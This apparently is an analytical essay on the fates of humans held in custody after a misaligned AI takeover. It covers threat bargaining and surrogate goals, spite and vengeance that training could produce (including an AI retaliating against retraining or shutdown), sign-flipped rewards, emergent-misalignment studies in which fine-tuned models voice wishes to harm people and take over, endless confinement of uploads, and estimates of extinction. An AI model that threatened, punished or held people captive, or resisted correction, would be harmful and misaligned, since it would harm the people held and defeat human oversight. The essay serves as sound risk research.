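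Animal behaviour researchers distinguish harm used as a means from harm done for its own sake. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (2024) illustrates the difference with two experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to take away a partner's food after the partner had stolen from them, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys seemed spiteful, because they were equally likely to do this to any partner who had more food, regardless of how the partner got it. A captor that hurts people as a means may stop when it gets what it wants, but a spiteful captor wouldn't have that reason to stop.

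### When a threat pays

Greenblatt expects threats against humans to lead to outcomes worse than death. He finds it unclear why anyone would otherwise want to do something so bad to a powerless group. In his notes for Redwood Research, he says the AI might make the threat itself, or another system might pay it to carry one out.

The target of the threat has to care about humans and have something the AI wants. Nobody on Earth would meet both conditions after a complete takeover. The target might be a rival AI with some loyalty to humans during the takeover, or an alien civilisation much later.

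Suppose an AI (the captor) holds a group of people, and another power (the guardian) cares about them. The captor demands resources worth 10 to each side and threatens to torture its captives if the guardian refuses. Torturing them would take effort worth 2 to the captor, and the guardian would consider it as bad as losing 100.

| What happens | Captor | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| The captor makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
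| The guardian gives in | +10 | −10 |
| The guardian refuses and the captor tortures its captives | −2 | −100 |
| The guardian refuses and the captor does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the guardian gives in with probability p, and the captor always carries out its threat when refused, a threat is worth

10p − 2(1 − p) = 12p − 2

to the captor. This is positive whenever p is above 1/6, so threats would pay even if the guardian refused four times out of five. The guardian does better by giving in if it thinks the captor is more than 10% likely to carry out the threat.

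Once the guardian has refused, torture only lowers the captor's payoff by 2. If they will never deal with each other again and nobody else is watching, the captor should give up, and a guardian that realises this will refuse. The threat works only if the captor has some reason to carry it out.

Reputation could be such a reason. If torturing these captives made each later guardian 5 percentage points more likely to give in, it would be worth 0.6 per later guardian, and four later guardians would be enough to outweigh the effort. The captor could also commit itself in advance. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents that must follow instructions others can inspect.

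A guardian can also commit itself to refusing threats. If it is certain to refuse, the captor's payoff from a threat is −2, so the captor does better by never making one. The guardian then loses nothing, whereas a guardian that always gives in loses 10 to every captor that threatens it.

But always refusing deters a captor only if the captor knows about the policy and responds to it. Suppose a fraction s of captors would threaten and torture regardless, perhaps because they had committed themselves before they learned of the policy. The guardian then loses 100 × s per captor on average by always refusing and 10 by always giving in, so refusing is better only if s is below 10%. The captives, who would be the ones tortured, might well prefer a guardian that gave in.

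The two sides can also make incompatible commitments. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can see that the other has done the same. Similarly, if a captor commits to torture unless its demands are met and a guardian commits to refusing them, the captives could be tortured even though neither side wants that. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, worries that threateners would punish agents for adopting hostile policies, such as never giving in, in order to discourage those policies.

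### Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

Baumann's essay is mainly about another way to protect people from threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at the Center, which tries to reduce s-risks, and Baumann named it and published it in 2017.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that gives threateners something harmless to target. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

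In the example above, the guardian would come to dislike the sphere as much as torture (−100), and the captor would need to be able to make one with an effort of 2. All the numbers in the table would then stay the same. The guardian would lose resources as often as before, but a failed negotiation would no longer hurt anyone.

It is hard to make the two threats equally attractive. If spheres take more effort to make than torture does, the captor will go back to threatening people. If they take less, it will make more threats. The balance could also change over time, because advances in mining might make spheres easier to produce, while other uses of platinum might make them harder. The captor might also threaten both at once to raise the stakes, so Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that the captor could threaten to build a bigger one instead. In *Challenges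 to implementing surrogate goals*, he adds that neither side will usually know exactly how attractive the two threats are to the other.

The captor must also believe that the guardian cares about the sphere. But a guardian that already cares about it has a reason to keep this secret, since anyone who finds out can exploit it. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. If the captor thinks the announcement is a bluff, it will threaten the captives as before, so the surrogate goal won't help but will do no harm.

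Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could follow such a policy. In one type of threat, someone says they will spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, they threaten to burn the $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat, and checked whether a model was as likely to give in to one as to the other.

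They tried four methods. The simplest was a prompt explaining the idea, and another was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples. The other two used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and respond to the translation with no information about its origin. One of these two used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

Fine-tuning and the separate prompts both worked much better than the simple prompt. The separate prompts also had the fewest side effects. In situations that involved burning money but no threat, they changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

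These results are encouraging, but the task was much easier than a real negotiation. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart. The study also did not test whether a threatener would switch to burning money. The models named in the study, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. Newer ones might follow the policy more reliably, but that would not solve the problem of convincing the threatener.

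For people in custody, the guardian would have to adopt the surrogate goal, and the people would probably have no way to ask it to. Developers would need to prepare an AI for this before any takeover. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use such arrangements anyway, but warns that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a safety rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans able to approve the change.

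### Spite and how training could produce it

A spiteful agent places negative value on someone else's welfare. If its own interests are worth S and the other's welfare is W, it tries to maximise S − kW, where k > 0 measures how spiteful it is. Even a little spite makes threats more attractive. If the captor in the example gets 1 point of satisfaction from torturing its captives, its net loss from carrying out the threat falls from 2 points to 1, and threats are worthwhile once the chance of the guardian giving in is above 1/11. If it gets 3 points, it gains by torturing them whatever the guardian does, so the guardian can no longer protect them by refusing.

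*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a slightly different definition, under which an agent is spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to harm. It also covers an AI that merely denies people what they want, which need not make their lives worse than death.

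Training could produce spite in several ways. The simplest is to reward AIs for beating one another. Suppose an AI can make a move that loses it 1 point and its rival 3. An AI rewarded only for its own score should never make that move. But if training rewards finishing ahead of the rival, the move helps because the AI gains 2 points on its rival, so training directly favours hurting others.

Spite might also benefit an AI because other AIs are more likely to accept its demands if they believe it will retaliate however much that harms it. An AI might also learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when they gain nothing.

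Spite could also arise because training never tests how an AI punishes others. Macé and colleagues give the example of AIs that cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. As long as they all cooperate, nobody punishes anyone, so training can't make the punishment milder. An AI could then leave training with a policy of unlimited retaliation that it had never used.

Of these possibilities, vengeance seems the most relevant to custody, because an AI might regard attempts to retrain it or shut it down as betrayals. A vengeful AI would also have a reason to keep the particular people it blamed, while one with a general taste for suffering could create new victims instead. Few humans have a general wish to harm others, but people everywhere wish to punish wrongdoers. Macé and colleagues note that various belief systems have included eternal torment for sinners, and they cite a review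 which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

Developers could reduce these pressures by scoring AIs on their own results instead of their rank, replacing some competitive games in training, and removing examples of pointless retaliation from the data. Macé and colleagues are not confident that this would work. Their proposals matter most if alignment fails, but in that case developers have failed to control the AI's goals, and it is unclear how much they could still influence its spite. Other AIs might also offer worse deals to an AI they knew was not spiteful, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

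The Center on Long-Term Risk's later work focuses less on conflict. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, describe a research programme on malicious personas. A persona is a bundle of related character traits that a language model can display. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* adds sadism and punitiveness to the traits of concern. It also says that if AIs are misaligned, indifferent ones would be better than malicious ones.

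### When a goal changes sign

An AI might also come to pursue the opposite of what its developers wanted. In 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI reported a small accident of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. While they were training a language model to write text that human raters liked, a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed another term, which kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write it. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

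Anyone who read the output could see that something had gone wrong. If a powerful AI's goal were reversed early in training, people would probably notice in the same way. The danger is greater if the reversal happens after people have stopped checking, or in a part of the system that has little effect until the AI is powerful.

A reversed goal also has to concern human welfare to be a disaster for captives. An AI whose goal was to minimize the number of paperclips would have no reason to torture anyone, but one whose goal was to make human lives as bad as possible would keep people alive to suffer, and might create many more of them, which would be an s-risk.

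Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI producing an outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. If developers wrote down everything humans value as a function V and gave it to an AI, that AI would be only one error away from an AI that maximised −V. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could also use V to identify the worst possible outcome. Yudkowsky argues that developers of early advanced AIs should keep their designs far from any that could lead to such outcomes, so that no simple error can turn one into the other.

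Yudkowsky considers a patch similar to a surrogate goal. The AI's goal becomes U = V + W, and under W the worst possible outcome is for a certain meaningless string to appear on a piece of paper. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with such pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thinks the patch would fail because the AI would have a reason to remove it. The papers would be a danger only because of W, so the AI could prevent that danger by deleting W from its successor's goal.

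Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its modified goal, and he does not consider the problem insurmountable. He likes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong that avoids the problem by scoring one excellent outcome +1, another excellent outcome −1 and everything else 0. The AI would then aim for an excellent outcome whether it maximised or minimised the score, though this depends on assumptions about which mixtures of outcomes it can bring about.

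Yudkowsky's own solution is to never give an early AI a full account of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and avoid any effects on the world that its operators had not approved. If people labelled examples for it, they would give deaths and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing such an AI's goal might still kill everyone, but the AI would have no description of anything worse to aim for.

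However, an AI with this protection would have no reason to prefer the less bad outcome if something went wrong and it had to choose between letting people die and letting them suffer horribly. An AI that understood human welfare precisely could choose correctly, but it would be more dangerous if its goal were reversed. Near misses pose a similar dilemma, because a better grasp of human values can make the remaining errors worse.

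### Hostility in current language models

Current language models sometimes express hostility that nobody intended to train into them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), later published in Nature, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without disclosing them to the user. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm or kill humans and a wish to take over the world. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

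The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report a rate of about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

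Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They asked two versions of each model, one trained on secure code and the other on insecure code, to complete neutral sentences. One sentence began with someone being betrayed by a person they trusted. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the victim end the friendship when it was trained on secure code, but the version trained on insecure code had the victim track the person down with a gun and make them beg for their life.

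Only two of the 12 models became more misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. When the researchers stopped training just before hostility emerged, the models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. Developers can therefore often avoid the problem if they look for it. The link with size is still worrying because takeover scenarios involve AIs far more capable than these.

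The hostility seems to draw on characters that the models learned from human writing. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) identified patterns of internal activity linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. Strengthening a single pattern in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and adjusting such patterns made misaligned models behave almost normally again. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

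Stories like Ellison's might therefore teach a model what a cruel AI is like without leading it to adopt that character. Training on the human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on the same material did.

A model with a stable goal of harming people should show that goal consistently, pursue it even when doing so sets back its other goals, and try to stop anyone from changing it. These studies mostly measure models' answers to short questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would sacrifice other goals to harm people or resist being changed.

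Some evidence about consistency suggests that many of these models have no such goal. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six kinds of harmful material. All six versions gave harmful answers to a larger share of questions when the researchers counted the worst of ten attempts than when they counted a single attempt, so the same model could answer the same question harmfully or harmlessly.

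The version trained on insecure code gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65% of the questions. Yet when the researchers described an aligned AI and a misaligned one and asked which it resembled, it chose the aligned one every time. The versions trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned one in at least 96% of trials. When the researchers showed the insecure-code version one of its most harmful answers beside an alternative, it picked its own answer only 14% of the time.

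Even those versions' answers might have reflected a role rather than an actual goal. Many of the harmful answers were also things like dangerous advice, which is very different from wanting someone to suffer for decades. But the results make it harder to dismiss malice in AI as purely fictional. Ordinary training on human writing gives models some representation of malice, and a narrow mistake later can bring it out.

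### Why few goals call for torture

The main objection is that very few goals would lead an AI to torture people. Yudkowsky argues that most simple goals would lead it to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills them. To do worse, it would have to want or identify a particular kind of terrible outcome, and such outcomes are a much smaller share of the possibilities. Greenblatt likewise thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them.

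This argument is strong for an AI whose goals have nothing to do with humans, but weaker for one trained on human writing, because that AI's goals would not be a random selection from everything an AI could want. Such an AI has some idea of cruelty and revenge, but that does not make spite likely, because it has also learned about kindness and developers train it to be helpful and not malicious.

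Threats are a more direct exception, since an AI that wants only paperclips could still torture people if someone who valued humans would give it paperclips to stop. But the AI would have reason to do this only if that party had something to offer, the threat could be made believable, and there was no better way to get paperclips. Trade would often be simpler, because the same party might give the AI paperclips to treat people well, and the AI would not risk wasting effort on torture or starting a war.

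If a threat succeeded, the captor might never hurt its captives, but it could keep them as hostages for its next demand. It would have to keep them alive, because dead hostages would be no use to it. Their best hope of relief would be a settlement that included their release. People held by a vengeful AI could hope for release only if the AI eventually decided it had punished them enough. An AI with a reversed goal would treat any comfort or release as a failure, so it would also prevent suicide.

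## Confinement without end

An AI might make captivity worse than death just by keeping people alive for long enough, without being cruel to them. Suppose a captive's life starts out worth 0.5 a year, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. Its value falls by 0.01 a year as the same rooms and the same company wear them down, then levels off at −0.5 after a century. If the captive dies of old age after 40 years, those years add up to +12, so surviving the takeover was better for them than dying in it. If they live for 100 years, the bad second half cancels out the good first half and the total is zero. If they live for 1,000 years, the total is −450, even though the AI has treated them the same way throughout.

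A long life isn't bad in itself. If the decline had levelled off at 0.1, the thousand years would have been worth +108. Over very long periods, the value of a person's life depends almost entirely on whether it settles slightly above or slightly below zero. Their condition might also improve with time, as it seems to have done for many people with locked-in syndrome. But those people had lived with it for years or decades, and there is no evidence of how people adapt over a thousand years.

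### Ordinary and extended lifespans

If the AI leaves human biology alone, old age limits each person's captivity to a normal lifespan. The AI could still hold the species captive indefinitely, with parents raising children who have never known anything else.

An AI that wanted to prevent deaths would have a reason to cure ageing, which would remove this limit. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of immortality. A medically immortal person never dies of natural causes but could still die in an accident or be murdered. A truly immortal person is invulnerable, which is hard to imagine for a physical being.

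A captive could live for an extremely long time without being immortal. Someone with the same chance q of dying every year will live about 1/q more years on average, so a yearly risk of one in a thousand gives them about a thousand years. An AI that removed every hazard it could find might reduce the risk to one in a million, giving them about a million years. This protection would also prolong the effects of anything else the AI had got wrong.

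### Copying, pausing and speeding up uploads

The AI would have even more control over how much time an upload experiences. If a computer runs an upload at s times normal speed, then

experienced time = s × calendar time.

An upload run at 1,000 times normal speed lives 1,000 years in one calendar year. A minute in the outside world lasts almost 17 hours for that person, so conversation with anyone running at normal speed would be nearly impossible. If the AI took a day to answer a complaint, the upload would wait about 2.7 years for the reply.

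Copying adds people instead of adding time to one person's life. A thousand copies that each run for a year at normal speed live a thousand years between them, but no copy lives for more than one year. The table compares these cases for a condition worth −0.4 a year, assuming the harm depends on how much time a person experiences.

| Form of custody | Calendar years | Years each person experiences | Value to each person |
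|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lifespan | 40 | 40 | −16 |
| Extended life | 1,000 | 1,000 | −400 |
| One upload at 1,000 times normal speed | 1 | 1,000 | −400 |
| A thousand copies at normal speed | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| One paused upload | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The copies together lose as much as the fast upload, which matters when judging the outcome as a whole, but none of them has to endure a thousand years. It is less clear what someone facing a scan should expect. They might live on as one of the copies, all of them, or none, depending on which theory of personal identity is right.

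A paused upload experiences nothing, and one that nobody ever restarts is effectively dead. But the AI could keep the file for millions of years and then run it, alter it, or sell it to several buyers. Running a few uploads would take so little energy that an AI with any motive to store people would probably have some motive to run them too. Unlike ordinary death, storage leaves future suffering possible for as long as the file exists.

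### The option to die

Estimates of how people might fare after an AI takeover are speculative, and they give no one a reason to end their life now. Anyone thinking about suicide should talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust, or call emergency services if they are in immediate danger.

In an imagined custody, being able to refuse further life would limit how much a person could expect to lose. Take the captive discussed earlier, whose remaining life is worth +20.2 if relief comes after two bad years and −12.8 if it never comes, so that survival is the better bet only when the chance of relief is above about 39%. If they could refuse further life after those two years, the worst total would be −0.8. With p as the chance of relief, survival is then better when

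20.2p − 0.8(1 − p) > 0,

which is true whenever p is above about 4%. The option would therefore make it reasonable to hold on for a much smaller chance of relief.

This calculation assumes that people judge their prospects correctly. A captive who wrongly concluded that relief would never come would give up thirty good years, worth 21. People tend to underestimate how well they will adapt, and despair can make improvement harder to imagine, so this mistake could be common.

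The option would also have to be usable. Someone too confused or frightened to ask wouldn't really have it, and neither would someone whose mind the AI had edited so that they never wanted to ask. A biological patient can refuse treatment, but an upload runs until whoever controls the computer stops it, and a backup could start the same life again. Some people, particularly those who expect their souls to survive death, might dread being uploaded more than dying, so they would need a chance to refuse before the scan.

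An AI told to preserve human life could take away the option of suicide without wishing anyone harm. Preventing suicide is the right policy in ordinary life, where crises often pass and other people can help. An AI that learned the rule in those conditions might keep applying it for centuries to a captive whose pain it did nothing to relieve.

In an online discussion of fates worse than extinction, one participant said that very few people today unambiguously want to die but cannot, and that adversarial life extension belongs mostly in horror or action films. Another replied that a mundane version happens all the time. The first agreed that uncaring and harmful life extension happens, but did not consider it adversarial because its purpose is not to cause suffering.

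This distinction affects how likely such custody is more than how it would feel. An AI would need one of the unusual motives behind deliberate harm to keep people alive in order to hurt them, but it could keep them alive uncaringly with only a goal of preventing deaths and no interest in what those lives were like. The first participant also described taking part in a few end-of-life discussions in which the others always honoured the person's wishes, once after a heated debate, whereas captives would have nobody but the AI to debate with.

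A custodian that respected a person's wish to die would first try to relieve the suffering, explain what might still change, and wait to see whether the wish lasted. If it did, the custodian would stop prolonging the person's life. For an upload, it would also have to delete the stored copies and measure the waiting period in experienced time, because a 30-day wait would last about 82 years for someone running at 1,000 times normal speed.

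### Whether endless life must become intolerable

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that endless life would become intolerable for humans, even without a captor. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) is named after a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that stops her ageing. After about 300 years she finds everything dull and empty, refuses to take more of the elixir, and dies.

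Williams distinguishes conditional desires, which people have only because they are alive, from categorical desires, which make them want to be alive. The desire for oxygen is normally conditional, while the desire to see one's children grow up is categorical. In Pereira and Timmerman's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire they have.
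2. They will then either become intolerably bored or develop entirely new categorical desires.
3. If they are intolerably bored, they have no reason to go on.
4. If their desires are entirely new, they have become so different that the person they are now has no reason to want that life.
5. So nobody now has a reason to live beyond that point.

Pereira and Timmerman use an example from McMahan to make the fourth step plausible. A 20-year-old will die within five years unless they take a cure, which would give them about sixty more happy years but completely change their tastes, friends and plans. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. But they also report an objection by the philosopher David Benatar that small children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults, yet clearly have a reason to grow up. An AI that edited its captives' personalities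 to keep them interested would be giving them something like McMahan's cure, while letting them change slowly over the centuries would be more like letting them grow up.

John Martin Fischer replies mainly to the first step. In *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła* (2016), a Polish translation of his 1994 essay "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", he objects that Williams seems to look for one activity that could absorb a person forever. An endless life could instead combine friendship, love, family, art, and intellectual and physical activity, even if each would be tedious on its own. It also wouldn't have to be absorbing all the time, since people think ordinary lives are worth living despite long periods of boredom or even pain.

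Fischer adds that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney to overcome a fear of heights may be delighted to reach the top and never want to climb a mountain again. But people who enjoy fine food, music or sex usually want them again, though not necessarily straight away. Such pleasures may never run out if enough time passes between them. In a later article, Fischer returned to the essay and argued that Williams's treatment of the subject had distorted the debate that followed.

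This seems a good answer to the claim that endless life must become intolerable for everyone. It is less reassuring about custody, because confinement could take away the variety Fischer relies on. People in a shelter with music, decent food and a few hundred neighbours would have some of that variety, but someone alone in a cell would have very little.

An AI might also prevent boredom by interfering with memory. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw points out that being bored by *Hamlet* the twentieth time depends on remembering the first nineteen. An AI could erase those memories or keep restarting an upload from the same saved state. Roy Perrett thinks a life of continual forgetting would be meaningless because the person would never know what progress they had made. That may be true, but a meaningless life can still be pleasant, so it isn't necessarily worse than death.

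Pereira and Timmerman mention Michael Cholbi's argument that if good things lose their value through repetition, bad things should become less bad. On this view, captives might eventually stop minding the tedium. They might also get used to humiliation, but there is less reason to expect them to get used to severe physical pain, which hurts even when it is familiar.

Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion, which is that some people might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. A person could find out only by living far longer than anyone has. Pereira and Timmerman reply that choosing to die is also a gamble, because it might mean missing an infinite amount of good.

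This gamble is much less dangerous if people can change their minds. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) asks readers whether they would take an elixir if it were irreversible and suicide were not an option. Makropulos had to keep taking her elixir to stay alive, so she could try three centuries of life and then decline a fourth. Captives would not choose which kind of elixir they received, and an AI trying to prevent deaths would have a reason to give them the irreversible one.

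### What isolation does to prisoners

Nobody has studied confinement lasting centuries. The closest evidence comes from prisons, where people in solitary confinement typically spend 22 to 24 hours a day in a cell with almost no social contact. *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 inmates, about 23% of whom had been in solitary. In the five whose results could be combined, isolated inmates had psychological symptoms 0.45 standard deviations worse than those of other inmates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average isolated inmate had worse symptoms than about two thirds of the others.

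This is a moderate effect, and it doesn't suggest that most people in solitary would be better off dead. But the comparison is with other prisoners, so it leaves out any harm done by imprisonment itself.

*Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates* (Kaba, Lewis and colleagues, 2014) used medical records from 244,699 incarcerations in New York City. Only 7.3% of these included any solitary confinement, but that group accounted for 53.3% of the 2,182 acts of self-harm. The odds of self-harm were 6.9 times as high for inmates who had spent time in solitary, after adjusting for gender, age, race or ethnicity, serious mental illness and length of stay.

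Isolation may not have caused all of this difference. The jails used solitary to punish rule-breaking, some of it violent, so these inmates may already have differed from others in ways the records did not capture. Self-harm was also most frequent shortly before people entered solitary. Inmates often told staff they were trying to avoid solitary, and the jails sometimes moved those who harmed themselves to a treatment setting instead. This makes it less likely that the experience of isolation caused every act, but it suggests that some people would accept injury to escape isolation. It does not show that they thought isolation was worse than death. Clinicians judged 103 of the acts, fewer than 5%, to be potentially fatal.

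Reviewers disagree about how strong this evidence is. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, another systematic review, grades the New York study's evidence as high quality, while Luigi and colleagues grade it as moderate. *Environmental risk factors for self-harm during imprisonment* (Stephenson, Harris and colleagues, 2025) says there is little high-quality evidence about how prison conditions such as solitary confinement affect self-harm.

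Some of the harm may continue after isolation ends. *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 229,274 people released from incarceration in North Carolina. Within a year of release, people who had ever been in restrictive housing were 24% more likely to die than those who had not, and 78% more likely to die by suicide. Differences between the groups before isolation could explain part of this, although the researchers adjusted for many of them. If isolation causes lasting damage, releasing a captive might not fully restore their welfare.

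These studies provide very little evidence about the effect of duration. *From Punishment to Treatment* reports that the median stay in New York City's jails was eight days. Two studies in Luigi and colleagues' review followed inmates' symptoms over time, with different results. One tracked people for up to two months in solitary and found that they improved overall. The other tracked them for up to three months and found that they stayed depressed and anxious while other inmates improved, but it lost some of its isolated participants. A third study found that people who had spent longer in solitary were more hostile.

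Custody also need not be solitary. An AI that kept people together in shelters would leave them much of what solitary confinement removes, so the prison evidence would apply to them only loosely. That evidence is more relevant to captives whom the AI separated to stop them plotting, and to uploads running alone. A lone upload running at 1,000 times normal speed would experience three months of isolation in just over two hours of real time.

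## How probable these outcomes are

Most published estimates concern whether humans would survive an AI takeover, not how the survivors would live. All are guesses by individuals or averages of such guesses, since nobody has data on takeovers. They also measure different things, and some authors count people as dead whom others would count as survivors.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In notes he published with Redwood Research in September 2025, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction, and the expected share of people then alive who would die is about 50%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he shows his inputs, so others can check and change the steps.

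He starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone as a by-product if the AI had no reason to prevent it. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about 20% likely that a small motive would not be enough. The chance that the motive exists and suffices is therefore

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or around 70%. He then allows a 30% chance that the motive is large, meaning more than one part in a thousand. A large motive would probably overcome the obstacles that defeat a small one, so he lowers the 20% to 15%, which gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72. He adds a little more because the AI might not want to expand quickly.

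This leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expected death toll is about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for half of that, and the rest is split roughly equally between outcomes where most but not all people die and outcomes where fewer die.

Greenblatt considers two smaller causes of death. He gives an 8% chance that many people die because the AI actively wants to kill them or do something equally bad to them, with a 4% chance of extinction. If expansion doesn't kill everyone, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

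If the three chances of extinction were independent, the chance that at least one of them came true would be

1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95) = 0.22,

which is close to his 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so total expected deaths are 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51. On these numbers, there is a 75% chance that somebody survives, but any particular person has only about a 50% chance.

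The result depends heavily on the 85%. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, mainly because developers could make an AI care about humans for their own sake only if alignment went very well, in which case there would probably be no takeover. Replacing 85% with 15% and keeping the other figures lowers the chance that a motive exists and suffices from 72% to 13%. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, however, Christiano says he could see the chance of an AI caring a bit going down to 50%, but not to 10%. His figure includes AIs that care in a hostile way, so it is not directly comparable with Greenblatt's.

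The reader also splits the estimate by motive: about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of the universe who solved alignment, and 5–10% for trade with aliens. On those numbers, where humans survive, it is mostly because aliens might want them. The survivors' lives would then depend mainly on the aliens, whereas in Greenblatt's version the AI's own preferences could matter a lot. So two people could agree on the chance of survival and still expect very different lives for the survivors.

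### Other estimates of survival

One critic of Greenblatt's numbers expects outcomes to cluster at the extremes. The critic gives a 29% chance of extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, the critic expects about 89% of people to die. We can reproduce that figure by treating the first two outcomes as the takeovers and assuming that half of all people die in the second, since (29 + 4)/37 = 0.89.

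The critic argues that people would fight an AI that was preparing to boil the oceans, and would either win or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids would also limit deaths until they failed, after which deaths would rise very fast. Fatal airliner accidents are a loose analogy, since roughly half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

These are good reasons to doubt that a takeover would kill exactly half of humanity, but Greenblatt's 50% is an average, which could also come from equal chances of everyone dying and nobody dying. The two actually disagree about how often a takeover would kill everyone. The argument about resistance is weaker on that question, because it assumes that people would see the takeover coming and that the AI could not disarm them without killing them.

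The more serious difficulty for custody is that the critic's 29% combines extinction with the survival of a remnant in a zoo, and there is no way to separate the two probabilities. Combining them may be sensible for someone who mainly cares how many people die, but the people in the zoo are the ones who might have been better off dead.

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that this is "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". That would include a takeover that killed two billion people and left about six billion alive under AI control, so his figure is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

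Another commenter in the thread, probably Greenblatt himself, first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill literally everyone if it killed that many. This implies a one-in-three chance of extinction. The commenter later lowered the 50% to 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of people would die. (Another participant calls someone making similar points "Ryan", which is Greenblatt's first name. If he did write the comment, it is not independent support for his later estimate.)

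Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website that human survival is very unlikely, but they give no probability. In his comments, Soares assigns a low probability to humanity surviving but being confined to the solar system with primitive technology. He says he is not arguing with high confidence against stranger outcomes, such as a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. He hasn't thought much about which outcome is more likely, because he thinks the difference matters little compared with losing the rest of the universe.

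### Who counts as dead

All these figures depend on how death is defined, and uploads and altered people are the hardest cases. Greenblatt's definition in the Redwood Research notes covers the unwanted uploading and drastic rewiring mentioned earlier, as well as any other change made without informed consent that the person would consider about as bad as death or worse. He would count someone as dead if an AI rewired their brain and left them in torment. His category of unwilling uploads explicitly includes people who object because they strongly dislike what happens to them after uploading.

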